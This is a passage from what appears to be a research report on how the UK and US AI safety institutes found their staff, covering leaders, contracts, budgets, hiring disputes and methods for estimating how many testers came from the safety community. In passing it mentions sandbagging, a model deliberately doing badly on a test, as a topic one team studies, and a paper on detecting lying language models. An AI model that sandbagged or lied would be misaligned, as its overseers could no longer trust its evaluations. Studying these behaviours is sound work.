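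Partner lists are also incomplete. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that grew out of effective altruism, was not among the 11 partners of October 2023, but by January it was building evaluation tasks for the institute. In July 2025 its British arm won a much larger contract, worth up to £5 million, to support research and evaluations on cyberattacks and on what AI systems can do autonomously. Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) recorded 18 bids, 13 of them from small or medium-sized firms. This work therefore depended on a supplier with EA roots, but 17 others had bid for it. Quality counted for 70% of the score and price for 20%, but the notice does not show how good the other bids were.

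The institute kept buying evaluations from outside suppliers as its own staff grew. A Contracts Finder (2025) notice describes a £2.3 million fund, running from October 2024 to March 2025, for evaluations that would "massively increase" the number the institute had. In November 2024 Faculty began another contract, worth £298,630, to help the institute's safeguards team describe possible attacks on AI systems, according to Contracts Finder (2024).

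### Staff and leadership by 2026

Published headcounts for 2026 differ. In May the New York Times reported roughly 100 employees, from intelligence agencies, academia and technology companies. The institute counts more than 100 technical staff, excluding its policy, operations and strategy teams. *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement that it was appointing a senior member of the institute's staff, described the institute's growth from dozens of staff to hundreds in two years. The newspaper's figure probably covers only technical staff. In November 2026 the institute said on its home page that it was "scaling quickly", while its careers page listed no open technical roles.

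In autumn 2025, Adam Beaumont replaced Ilott as interim director, the best-known change in the institute's leadership. Beaumont had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that intercepts communications and defends against cyberattacks. In *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, Transformer expected the appointment to strengthen the institute's ties with the intelligence agencies. Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, called it a step away from safety and towards security and defence.

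But the intelligence agencies had been involved from the start. Three of the seven founding members of the taskforce's advisory board held national security posts, one of them as director of GCHQ. Beaumont's appointment moved that influence from the board to the top of the staff, though a change of director is little evidence of who runs the tests. He did not stay long, and by August 2026 he was returning to GCHQ, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

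His successor, Henry de Zoete, had founded a technology company and worked as a ministerial adviser. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*, he led the Bletchley summit and the creation of the institute while he was Sunak's AI adviser. Burnikell became chief strategy officer at the same time. Neither man is a machine learning researcher, and both had helped to set up the institute in 2023.

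Most of the early research leaders have left or stepped back. In February 2024, Hogarth used four people to attract applicants, namely Irving, Gal, Leung and Summerfield. The careers page now describes Irving and Gal as former staff. Leung became the prime minister's AI adviser in August 2025 and divided her time between Downing Street and the institute. She gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 because of personal circumstances and became the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Only Summerfield was still listed as a research director on the institute's "About" page in mid-2026. Rajkumar left the civil service in August 2024, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024).

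Irving left the institute with members of its alignment team, and in June 2026 they founded a new organisation with researchers from Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies the theory of how AI systems learn. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reported its launch under the name Sequent, which it later changed to Resolution. The departures mainly affected research into making AI safe, for which the alignment team had run a £30 million programme, and affected the testing of new models less directly. But the institute also lost its chief scientist to a nonprofit that hopes to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. The founders admitted that experienced alignment researchers were scarce and that their own hiring might make the shortage worse.

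These departures are not enough to calculate a turnover rate, because announcements cover senior people far better than ordinary testers. The New York Times wrote that some staff think of the work as a government "tour of duty", which suggests that many never planned to stay. A team of 100 that loses 20 people a year may need 60 replacements over three years to stay the same size, but a headcount taken on one day would not show that hiring.

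The job someone held before joining the institute is better evidence of where the institute found them than the job they took after leaving. Tom Reed worked mostly on pre-deployment testing at the institute, then moved to GovAI, an AI policy think tank, and became a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026. Brigit Goebelbecker, who worked on the institute's strategy, left to run the Cooperative AI Foundation. Neither move shows that the person belonged to the safety community when the institute hired them, because people can become interested in AI risk, and make friends who share that interest, while working there.

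## How the United States staffed its institute inside NIST

When the Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it named NIST as the host but did not name a director. The Commerce Department (2023) planned to bring in expertise from universities, companies, other agencies and civil society. By then, Britain's taskforce had been hiring for more than four months.

### The first leaders

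Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo chose the institute's director and chief technology officer in February 2024. Five more leaders joined them on 16 April, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. FedScoop's *Raimondo announces picks for U.S. AI Safety Institute’s director, CTO* and SiliconANGLE (2024) reported where most of the seven had worked before.

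| Leader | Post | Previous workplace |
|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director | White House National Economic Council |
| Elham Tabassi | Chief technology officer | NIST |
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety | Alignment Research Center |
| Adam Russell | Chief vision officer | Information Sciences Institute, a university research centre in California |
| Mara Campbell | Acting chief operating officer and chief of staff | Economic Development Administration, part of the Commerce Department |
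| Rob Reich | Senior adviser | Stanford University |
| Mark Latonero | Head of international engagement | White House National AI Initiative Office |

Four of the seven came from within the federal government and two from universities. Only Christiano came from an alignment organisation, but his share of the testing work was probably much larger than one in seven. NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024) lists his duties as designing and running tests of frontier models, mainly for abilities that matter to national security. He had founded the Alignment Research Center, where he started the testing project that became METR. Before that he had led a language model alignment team at OpenAI.

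Judging by their previous jobs, none of the other six had specialised in testing frontier models. Some of the people best placed to do the job, other than Christiano, worked at METR, which is also part of the safety community.

### The dispute over Christiano

In March 2024, before the government had confirmed Christiano's appointment, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff members and scientists were threatening to resign over it. They reportedly feared that his ties to effective altruism and longtermism, a related view that prioritizes humanity's long-term future, would compromise the institute's objectivity. The article also alleged that the decision had come directly from Raimondo and that officials had rushed him through the hiring process.

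VentureBeat's story relied on "at least two" anonymous sources who, it said, had direct knowledge of the situation. It did not say whether they worked at NIST or how many people had threatened to leave. Some readers concluded that the sources were probably outsiders, since a journalist would normally mention that a source was on the staff. Others replied that a source who feared discovery might have asked the journalist to leave that out. The article is reasonable evidence that somebody in or near NIST objected, but weak evidence that many people did.

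The objections may also have been about procedure. In December 2023, members of the House Science Committee from both parties criticised NIST for failing to announce a competition for research grants connected with the institute. According to VentureBeat, they were mainly concerned about a possible grant to RAND, which the outlet had linked to effective altruism. A NIST scientist who had followed that dispute could have disliked a hurried appointment regardless of Christiano's beliefs.

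Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy nonprofit, defended the choice in the same article. President Biden's executive order on AI had directed NIST to work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and Kaushik called Christiano "extremely qualified" for that work. The description was generous, because Christiano's degrees in mathematics and computer science are much more relevant to testing models than to knowledge of weapons. Kaushik also welcomed the speed of the hire because the order had set tight deadlines.

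But Kaushik sympathised with the scientists too. He said NIST was used to careful measurement and was now trying to evaluate "hypothetical risks" from general-purpose models. If an appointment made NIST's best scientists quit, he hoped Raimondo would weigh that loss and reconsider. Counting only recruits would miss such losses, and a new tester who drives away two experienced measurement scientists may leave the institute with less capacity than before. Raimondo went ahead with the appointment the following month, and no resignations over it seem to have become public.

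### Agreements and first tests

The institute reached its first agreements with developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The agreements let it test major new models before and after release. In the first such test it made public, it and the UK institute jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released the model on 22 October.

Britain announced in February 2024, more than eight months before Sonnet came out, that it was already testing models before release. Most of that gap came from the later American start, as the two teams took similar amounts of time. Britain's announcement came almost eight months after Hogarth arrived as chair, and Sonnet was released about eight and a half months after Kelly's appointment.

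The Americans kept a similar pace with much less money, but they had British help. They ran some of their tests on Inspect, the UK institute's software, and worked alongside a British team that had been testing for months. Christiano had arrived only six months before Sonnet's release, and his team would probably have needed longer without that help.

Goldman (2026), in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, reported new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, which expanded the list of cooperating companies. The Commerce Department removed the details from its website that month without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

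### Changes at the top after January 2025

Kelly stepped down shortly after President Trump took office in January 2025. Goldman reported that she then joined Anthropic as head of "beneficial deployments". Campbell's post also changed hands, and NIST (2026) listed Andrew Kane as chief of staff in a March 2026 presentation.

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns as director. Burns had done alignment research at OpenAI and had been on Anthropic's technical staff since December 2024, so he would have been the first director from the safety community. Transformer reported that the White House removed him four days into his tenure. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that the White House acted after realising he had worked for Anthropic.

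*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the Commerce Department's milder version, in which Burns was still onboarding when the department chose someone else. The accounts differ on whether he ever properly took up the post, but in both he had no time to affect the testing.

The main problem seems to have been that he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was in a dispute with the company, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Christiano kept his job despite his well-known ties to effective altruism and his past work for OpenAI. Because of the dispute, the institute lost a director with recent experience of frontier models, and similar candidates from Anthropic might now hesitate to apply.

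Chris Fall, who got the job instead, had worked in government science and defence research. He had spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for federal agencies. Before that he had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science. He had also held senior posts in naval research and at the White House science office.

Fall resigned in July after three months. The news site Axios reported in *Scoop* that, according to a Commerce official, the department had always meant the appointment to be temporary, but the department's statement in April had simply presented him as the next director. Arvind Raman took over as acting head. He had become director of NIST on 30 June and was a former dean of engineering at Purdue University.

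The Commerce Department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still vacant in November. In October, the administration was planning to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

### Whether Christiano is still in post

Christiano stayed through most of this turnover, and Transformer still described him as head of AI safety in mid-2026. On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, announced that he was joining its board. The foundation called him a "Senior Tech Advisor" at the US institute and said he would take no part in any matter involving OpenAI, or in any model evaluation.

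Other accounts disagree about how much of a government job Paul Christiano kept. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) described his advisory role in the past tense. The next day, Financial News (2026) reported that he had left the institute but still advised a safety office in the Commerce Department. On 16 November, Patel (2026) introduced him to podcast listeners in *Paul Christiano* as once again the head of the Alignment Research Center and a former head of AI safety at the institute.

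His withdrawal from evaluations matters more for the institute's testing capacity than his title does. The institute had lost its best-known tester by September 2026 at the latest, after almost two and a half years. Comparing its tests from before and after he withdrew might have shown how well the team could work without him, but outsiders cannot do this because the administration had stopped the institute from publishing its assessments in June.

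### Money

Congress provided up to $10 million for the institute in March 2024, four months after the administration had announced it. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported funding of $10 million for each of the three fiscal years through 2026. A loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund added $10 million spread over fiscal years 2025 and 2026, bringing the 2026 total to about $15 million.

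The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated how much money the institute would need to carry out the tasks the Trump administration had given it. A limited version, costing $26 million a year, would run basic evaluations of new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A fully equipped version, costing $84 million, would also test more often, work closely with the intelligence agencies and represent the United States in international standards bodies.

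The $84 million figure is therefore a poor measure of the shortfall in testing alone. Basic testing would need about $11 million more than the institute had in 2026, while the full programme would need $69 million more. IFP made its estimates by talking to members of leading evaluation organisations and comparing its staffing figures with those of bodies such as the UK institute. Its larger total is close to the British budget partly because of this method, so the similarity doesn't independently confirm that a testing institute needs that much.

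The administration asked for $27 million for fiscal year 2027, according to IFP. A bill that the House science committee approved unanimously in June 2026 would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thought the institute would eventually need nearly $100 million. He proposed an amendment for that amount but withdrew it.

### The two institutes compared

| | UK institute | US institute |
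|---|---|---|
| Annual funding in 2026 | £66 million (about $86 million) | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of the UK institute's staff |
| Top ordinary salary | £145,000 (about $189,000) | $195,200 |
| Nationality of technical staff | Almost any | US citizens only |

The conversions assume $1.30 to the pound. Transformer, which made the staff comparison, put British funding at almost six times the American figure, while the Associated Press put it at about eight times. The difference comes mainly from whether the loan is counted, since $86 million is about 5.7 times $15 million and 8.6 times $10 million.

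Transformer didn't specify whether its comparison covered all staff or only technical staff. If it covered only technical staff, the US institute had about 30 of them. An estimate based on the budget gives a similar number. IFP put the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, then added 10% for other overheads and 18% of the new total for contracts and computing, which comes to about $454,000 per employee. At that rate, $15 million would pay for 33 people and $10 million for 22.

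This check is rough because IFP used one salary for everyone, which is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers. Guest researchers and staff on loan from other agencies may also do much of the work at little cost to the institute.

NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* listed six teams in September 2026, covering agent security, real-world use, chemistry and biology, cyberattacks, frontier model assessment, and partnerships. With thirty people, the teams would average five each, so two resignations from the same team could remove 40% of the people working on a subject. The UK institute could lose two people from a larger team with less disruption.

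### Hiring under federal rules

The top ordinary salaries are similar, so pay alone does not explain the difference in size. The American rate is the top of the standard federal scale for Washington in 2025, and IFP noted that special hiring categories allow more for senior researchers. However, the US institute competes more directly with Californian AI companies on pay. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the experts the institute needed could easily earn more in the private sector. He hoped to recruit people for "tours of duty", much as some British staff describe their own time in government.

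Citizenship was a larger handicap, because many machine learning researchers in the United States are foreign nationals and the institute cannot employ them. Its British counterpart can sponsor visas. The institute's second office, in San Francisco, probably made hiring easier than it would have been with only the Washington office, because people could leave an AI company or a Bay Area nonprofit for the government without moving across the country.

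The institute could also bring in people outside the ordinary federal hiring process. One of its job notices, which FreshGovJobs reposted, used direct-hire authority, which lets agencies skip some of the usual competition. NIST could use it because of a "severe shortage of candidates". In *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a recruiting call from December 2025, NIST also offered guest research posts and collaborations with nonprofits. It sought software engineers, AI researchers, biologists, cybersecurity experts and measurement specialists. By the end of September 2026, none of the six teams was hiring.

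The backgrounds of ordinary testers are harder to find than those of the leaders. IFP's *Jason Liang* profiles one member of the technical staff. Liang studied computer science and mathematics at MIT, managed products at Scale AI and then held a technology policy fellowship in the House of Representatives. That career does not show whether he belonged to the safety community.

### What the team produced

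By early May 2026 the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, according to an agency press release cited by Goldman. That is about two a month since the first company agreements, a respectable rate for a team of roughly 30, though the total does not measure how thorough the tests were.

According to Transformer, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the US institute. The US institute has a third of the UK institute's staff, but that does not easily explain why it had no findings listed at all. The companies may have left out American findings that were secret, or the US institute may have spent its time measuring what the models could do instead of looking for weaknesses in their safeguards.

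Transformer nevertheless wrote that people widely credit the institute with "some of the strongest technical talent in Washington". Its only named example was Christiano, who withdrew from evaluations soon afterwards. Transformer is not a neutral judge of recruits from the safety community, because its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has also paid for much of that community. It was also comparing the institute with other government offices, few of which had anyone who tested frontier models.

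In 2026, OpenAI asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support, ABC News reported. OpenAI has reason to know how good the testers are, but a company might also prefer a voluntary tester to a regulator, so its support is only modest evidence of the team's skill.

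## Estimating how many staff came from the safety community

Neither institute has published a breakdown of its staff by background, and no outsider seems to have made a full count. The public evidence consists of leaders' biographies, figures from training programmes, lists of partners and a few journalistic investigations, most of it produced for other purposes. Any percentage has to be estimated from these sources, and it depends heavily on who counts as a safety-community recruit.

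### Making the count

The first step is to choose a date for the count. Hogarth announced Geoffrey Irving as a research director on 5 February 2024. Irving wrote in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that he had joined in December 2023 and officially started in April 2024. He would therefore be on a list of everyone who had accepted a job by 5 February, but not on a list of everyone at work that day.

The next step is to list everyone on the team on that date, with a row for each person, including those whose names are not public. Leaving them out would shrink the total and distort the share. The researcher then separates technical staff, who build, run and analyse tests, from policy and support staff. If 40 of 100 technical staff and five of 50 other staff came from the safety community, the share is 40% for the technical team but 30% for the whole institute.

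The counter then codes each person's career using only the jobs, training, grants and publications that came before they joined, because staff can also form ties to the safety community afterwards. For example, staff at the UK institute mentor people on the MATS training programme, according to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*.

Each entry is "yes", "no" or "unknown", with a public source. It helps if two people code the list separately and report how many cases they disagreed on. They should use only professional histories, not friendships or guesses about beliefs. A CV doesn't show how worried a person is about AI, and other people couldn't check a count based on guesses.

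*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used a similar method to estimate that the whole field had about 600 full-time technical workers and 500 others. The author looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and published work, then made "an intuitive guess". Readers soon found one organisation listed twice, with 10 staff in one row and 40 in the other. Another reader noticed that the author kept revising the figures for past years upwards, and suggested that the current total might be 50% to 100% higher than estimated.

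The size of the field doesn't usefully limit estimates of the share of institute staff who came from it. The same author had estimated about 300 technical workers in 2022. If all 23 of the UK institute's researchers in February 2024 had come from that group, they would have made up less than 8% of it.

### Three definitions

A narrow definition counts people whose last job before government was at an alignment or EA organisation, such as Redwood Research or 80,000 Hours. This is the easiest to check, and few people would dispute the cases it includes. But it leaves out people who spent years on alignment at a large AI company.

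The middle definition adds people from company safety teams and graduates of safety training programmes such as MATS. It fits the question of dependence best, because most people with the frontier model experience that the early testers needed were in those groups. However, it also counts engineers who joined a company's safety team for ordinary career reasons and might have gone into government anyway.

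A broad definition adds anyone who has received a grant for AI safety or published research on it. This includes university academics whose work the community funded and people whose only connection to it is a single paper. As AI safety becomes a normal research subject, the share of staff who meet this definition will rise even if the institutes recruit from the same places as before.

The main figure should use the middle definition, with figures for the other two beside it to show how much the estimate depends on the definition. Fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service need a separate rule, because their only tie to the community may be the source of their stipend. Counting them only under the broad definition is reasonable if done consistently.

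### The British leaders of February 2024

The four research leaders whom Hogarth presented to applicants in February 2024 have unusually well-documented careers, so they make a good test of the definitions.

| Leader | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | No | Yes | Yes |
| Jade Leung | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yarin Gal | No | No | Yes |
| Chris Summerfield | No | No | Disputed |
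| Share | 0% | 50% | 75% or 100% |

Irving fails the narrow test because he came from DeepMind's AGI safety team, although he is one of the best-known alignment researchers. Leung came from OpenAI's governance team. Hogarth called her a pioneer of "safety protocols", which is a fair reason to count her, but a coder who accepted only technical safety teams would exclude her and get a middle share of 25%.

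Gal qualifies under the broad definition because he co-wrote *How to Catch an AI Liar*, a 2023 paper on detecting when language models lie. Summerfield is harder to classify. He co-wrote a 2022 paper with DeepMind researchers on training a language model to write statements that people with different opinions could accept, which some researchers would call alignment and others social science.

The estimate also depends on whether "previous" means only the last job or every earlier one. Before OpenAI, Leung worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which was then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Counting every earlier job, and treating that centre as an EA organisation, would raise the share under the narrow definition from 0% to 25%.

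Someone could therefore report almost any figure for these four people without saying anything false about them, so a percentage is almost meaningless without a definition of who counts as coming from the safety community.

### When some careers are unknown

Most testers are much less visible than these four. Suppose an institute has 100 technical staff and a researcher can trace 60 of them, of whom 24 qualify under the middle definition. That is 40% of those traced, but it is the share for the whole team only if the 40 untraced staff qualify at the same rate.

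Without that assumption, the true share of the 100 staff could be anywhere from 24%, if none of the 40 untraced people qualify, to 64%, if they all do. In general, with N staff, q known to qualify and u unknown, the share lies between q/N and (q + u)/N. The gap between these limits is u/N, so only tracing more people can narrow it. If the counter traced another 20 people and eight of them qualified, the range would shrink to between 32% and 52%.

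The range widens further because the headcount is uncertain. The UK institute says only that it has "100+" technical staff. If it had 120, the 24 confirmed cases would give a range of 20% to 70%.

A random sample would work better than a long list of people who are easy to find. Suppose the institute picked 30 of its 100 technical staff at random, traced every one and found that 12 qualified. The estimate would again be 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 25% to 55%. This interval is narrower than the range from tracing twice as many people through search engines. Only someone with the full staff list, such as the institute or a public auditor, could draw this sample.

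The same arithmetic applies to the surveys that training programmes publish. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024) reported that 78% of its 72 respondents were working on alignment. Those respondents were 46% of the alumni from the first four programmes. The other 54% did not respond, so the share of all alumni working on alignment could have been anything from 36% to 90%. The true share was probably well inside that range, but people who stay in a field are more likely to answer its surveys, so 78% is more likely to be too high than too low.

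### What the public record contains

The Frontier AI Taskforce came closest to publishing an official breakdown in September 2023, when it listed five organisations where its researchers had experience. Three of the five belonged to the safety community, but that doesn't mean 60% of the researchers came from it. If the team had ten researchers, the list would be consistent with either three or seven of them coming from those three organisations. "Experience" might also mean an internship several years earlier.

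Author lists on the institutes' papers are a better source of names. The papers usually show which authors worked for the institute, and a researcher can then look up each author's earlier jobs. But the lists leave out people who maintain software or work on secret tests, and the joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet named no individual testers.

Some alumni of training programmes are easy to trace. Joseph Bloom heads model transparency at the UK institute, and MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* features him as a former participant. He counts under the middle definition. His team studies problems such as sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

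The totals are much less useful because they combine several employers. According to *Apply to MATS 9.0*, more than 200 alumni worked at a group of employers that included the UK institute, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, RAND and several safety nonprofits. That figure is consistent with 2% of them working at the institute, which would be about four people, or with 15%, which would be about 30 people and nearly a third of a technical team of 100.

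MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 responses. It asked whether they worked for government, but its main results table gives shares only for AI safety organisations and frontier developers. MATS warned that the survey was "heavily skewed" towards successful and engaged alumni, and treated the results as an upper limit on the programme's effect.

ARENA, a London programme that teaches engineering skills for alignment research, has published smaller numbers. Four of the 33 participants in its autumn 2024 course had full-time AI safety jobs by the end, according to the *ARENA 4.0 Impact Report*. The *ARENA 8.0 Impact Report* counted six people with confirmed jobs, all of whom had received their offers before the course began. Neither figure shows how many went to a government institute. Training dates also matter, because a count could wrongly credit the programme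 with recruits who, like those six, already had job offers when they started the course.

Fellowship figures are similarly hard to use. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* counted more than 50 Horizon fellows placed in public policy roles but gave no separate number for the US testing institute. Most of these jobs involve advising officials or lawmakers, so even a complete list of fellows would be little help in identifying who runs tests.

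For the UK institute in 2023 and early 2024, the record rules out a share near zero under the middle definition, but it is not good enough to distinguish 30% from 70%. The first recruits included people with experience at three safety organisations, and two of the four research leaders in February 2024 met the definition. The share in 2026 is more uncertain because the team has roughly tripled since May 2024, and Irving and Gal, who were among those four leaders, have left.

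The American figures are even weaker. Paul Christiano qualified under all three definitions when he joined. If he were the only person a researcher could trace in a technical team of 30, the share from the safety community could be anywhere from 3% to 100%. A count of that team would have to start with a staff list from NIST.

### What journalists found

In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, the British journalism nonprofit The Citizens published *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1*, which investigated the taskforce for conflicts of interest with technology companies and ties to effective altruism. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* presented the findings to a wider audience.

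The investigation covered four people: Matt Clifford, Yoshua Bengio, David Krueger and Paul Christiano. It documented some real connections. Krueger had received five grants, worth $2.34 million in total, from funders linked to effective altruism, and had worked as a freelance career mentor for 80,000 Hours. Christiano had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy when it gave $30 million to OpenAI, where he worked at the time. It is reasonable to ask about such connections when someone advises a government on AI companies.

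The Citizens wrote that the taskforce included "several adherents" of effective altruism (EA), but presented evidence of EA ties for only two of the four people it discussed. Its concerns about Clifford and Bengio involved money from Google and from DeepMind's founders. It also treated all four as members of the taskforce, although Clifford, Bengio and Christiano sat on the advisory board and only Krueger was helping with the research. The investigation therefore adds only one person to a count of testing staff, and Krueger probably qualifies only under the broad definition.

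Byline Times also strengthened the claim slightly, writing that Krueger had "personally received" about $2.3 million, whereas The Citizens had written only that he received funding. Grants of this size to an academic usually pay for students, staff and computers, so "personally" suggests a private benefit that neither version showed.

Byline Times inferred from these ties that the taskforce risked "being unduly influenced by private interests". Its evidence showed how such influence could arise, but not that it had changed a decision. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology did not answer the outlet's questions. The taskforce had already said that all appointments would follow the department's normal conflict-of-interest policy. The department also published a register of Hogarth's interests as chair, but it does not cover the researchers.

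Politico reported on the same connections in both countries. Its British story, which Byline Times cited, covered the Alignment Research Center and the influence of "Silicon Valley doomers" on Rishi Sunak's AI plans. That influence on policy could be the same whether the taskforce had two testers from the community or 20.

The American investigation, Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), was more detailed. It documented more than a dozen fellows whom Open Philanthropy paid through Horizon. They worked for four senators and two congressional committees, at the defence, homeland security and state departments, and at think tanks. Bordelon did not list NIST among their workplaces. The article predates the US institute, so it cannot be evidence about the institute's staff.

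Critics in the article saw a conflict of interest. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected to fellows working on issues in which their funder had an interest. Open Philanthropy replied that it was not actively involved in choosing, training or placing the fellows. Horizon said it did not select people for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. But Bordelon had found a 2022 Open Philanthropy document saying the programme would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it did not expect them to hold any particular worldview. The replies are believable as an account of the later programme but less consistent with the 2022 document.

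Bordelon also wrote that researchers affiliated with effective altruism "largely dominate" Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI. The article gave no count or definition to support this. The claim may have fairly described the best-known advisers in October 2023, but it can't be used to estimate how many of the taskforce's staff had that affiliation.

Other outlets made stronger claims when they repeated the American story. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, wrote in Fortune that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence", although Bordelon had found many of the placements on Horizon's public website. Lazzaro's summary left out Horizon and both organisations' replies, so readers could easily think that Open Philanthropy had placed the fellows itself.

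EA Forum members disagreed about how fair Politico had been. In *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, one reader complained that Politico held EA's critics to a lower standard of evidence than EA's defenders. Another thought the conflict-of-interest concern was "very reasonable", given Open Philanthropy's investments and seats on company boards, but guessed that other industries' efforts in Washington would look no better.

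Two years later, the conservative Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, plus others in the White House and the defence and commerce departments. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, but the only Commerce fellow the newspaper described had worked on export controls in a different bureau. A person close to Horizon said that the fellows held a wide range of views and that some were sceptical of effective altruism.

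### Common errors

Guilt by association is the most common mistake in this debate. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* connected four facts: Open Philanthropy had funded RAND, RAND had helped shape Biden's executive order on AI, NIST had created its institute under that order, and the institute had hired Christiano. The article described this as a "broader pattern of influence". Even if every connection is accurate, Christiano is the only tester in the chain. Anyone counting staff can avoid this mistake by coding what each person did and ignoring what their employer's funders did elsewhere.

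Leaders' biographies are public, but counting only leaders can reverse a comparison between countries, depending on the definition used. Under the narrow definition, one of the seven American leaders of April 2024 qualifies (14%) and none of the four British leaders do. Under the middle definition, the American share stays at 14% and the British share rises to 50%. Leaders also change faster than teams. In November 2026 the AI Security Institute listed two research directors, Summerfield and Pawan Mudigonda, who came from the DeepMind group behind AlphaEvolve, a system that uses AI to improve algorithms. Judging by these career descriptions, neither director meets the middle definition, but the 100 or more people below them might have quite different backgrounds.

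Public profiles create a less obvious bias, because researchers leave more traces than engineers or security specialists. Suppose a team has 40 researchers, half of whom came from the safety community, and 60 other technical staff, of whom ten did. The true share is 30%. Someone who traces 36 of the researchers and 24 of the others would expect to find 18 researchers and four others from the safety community, or 37% of the 60 people traced. They could correct this by calculating the share for each group separately and weighting it by the group's size, if the institute published those sizes.

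Counting contractors and secondees can raise or lower the estimated share. The AI Security Institute mentions secondments and consulting contracts on its careers page, but its headline staff number may or may not include people in these roles. If 40 of 100 employees and six of 30 full-time contractors came from the safety community, including the contractors would lower the share from 40% to 35%.

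Organisations that work for the institute are harder to count as staff. Of the taskforce's 11 partners in October 2023, four (36%) came from the safety community. But of the seven early contracts, only Rethink Priorities', worth about 11% of their total value, went to a supplier with roots in effective altruism. These contracts do not cover all of the institute's spending, and some partners may have helped for free or under other agreements. Adding suppliers to the staff total properly would require the hours each one worked, which the contract notices do not give.

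## Whether the skills were scarce

How hard it was to replace the recruits from the safety community depends on why other candidates were hard to get, so even an exact count of those recruits would not measure it. Few people may have had the skills, or plenty may have had them but been unwilling to work for government pay, or the government may have been unable to find and vet willing candidates in time. Higher pay can fix the second problem, and patience or new rules can fix the third, but if hardly anyone has the skills, somebody has to train new people first.

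Suppose a government needs ten testers within three months and has this pool of candidates:

| | Everyone | Outside the safety community |
|---|---|---|
| Able to do the work | 400 | 250 |
| Also willing to accept government pay | 40 | 10 |
| Also able to start within three months | 10 | 1 |

Without the safety community, the government would have one tester after three months. If it could wait for all the willing candidates to pass their checks, it would have the ten it needs. If it could also pay much more, it could choose from up to 250 people. Evidence about one of these figures is easily misapplied to another. Many applications show that people are willing to do the work, but not that they can do it. Nor does one skilled researcher's willingness to take a large pay cut show that skilled people were rare.

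### People with the skill in 2023

Probably only dozens of people had designed a dangerous capability evaluation by mid-2023, though nobody seems to have counted them. Technical AI safety had only about 300 full-time workers in 2022, and testing was a small part of the field. METR, then called ARC Evals, had "a small team of employees and contractors". Most of the other experienced testers worked for the big AI developers.

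*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) argued that developers must be able to identify dangerous abilities such as offensive hacking and strong manipulation. Ten of its 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind. Within a year of the paper's publication in May 2023, the two governments had brought in four of the others: Jade Leung and Paul Christiano as senior staff, Divya Siddarth on secondment and Yoshua Bengio as an adviser. But several of the authors specialised in policy, so authorship is better evidence that someone wanted these tests than that they could build them.

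The science department told Britain's civil service regulator that the institute needed skills that "could not be found across government", according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The department had a reason to put this strongly, because it was asking for an exemption from normal hiring rules. The intelligence agencies had some AI specialists. Adam Beaumont, for example, had led an AI research lab before he became the institute's interim director, according to his official biography, *Interim Director*. But an agency that needs such people might not release them.

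The institute had hired well-known researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind, but TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reported that it still lacked the right expertise to look for dangers in a model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Most people with that expertise worked inside the AI companies.

### How long the work takes to learn

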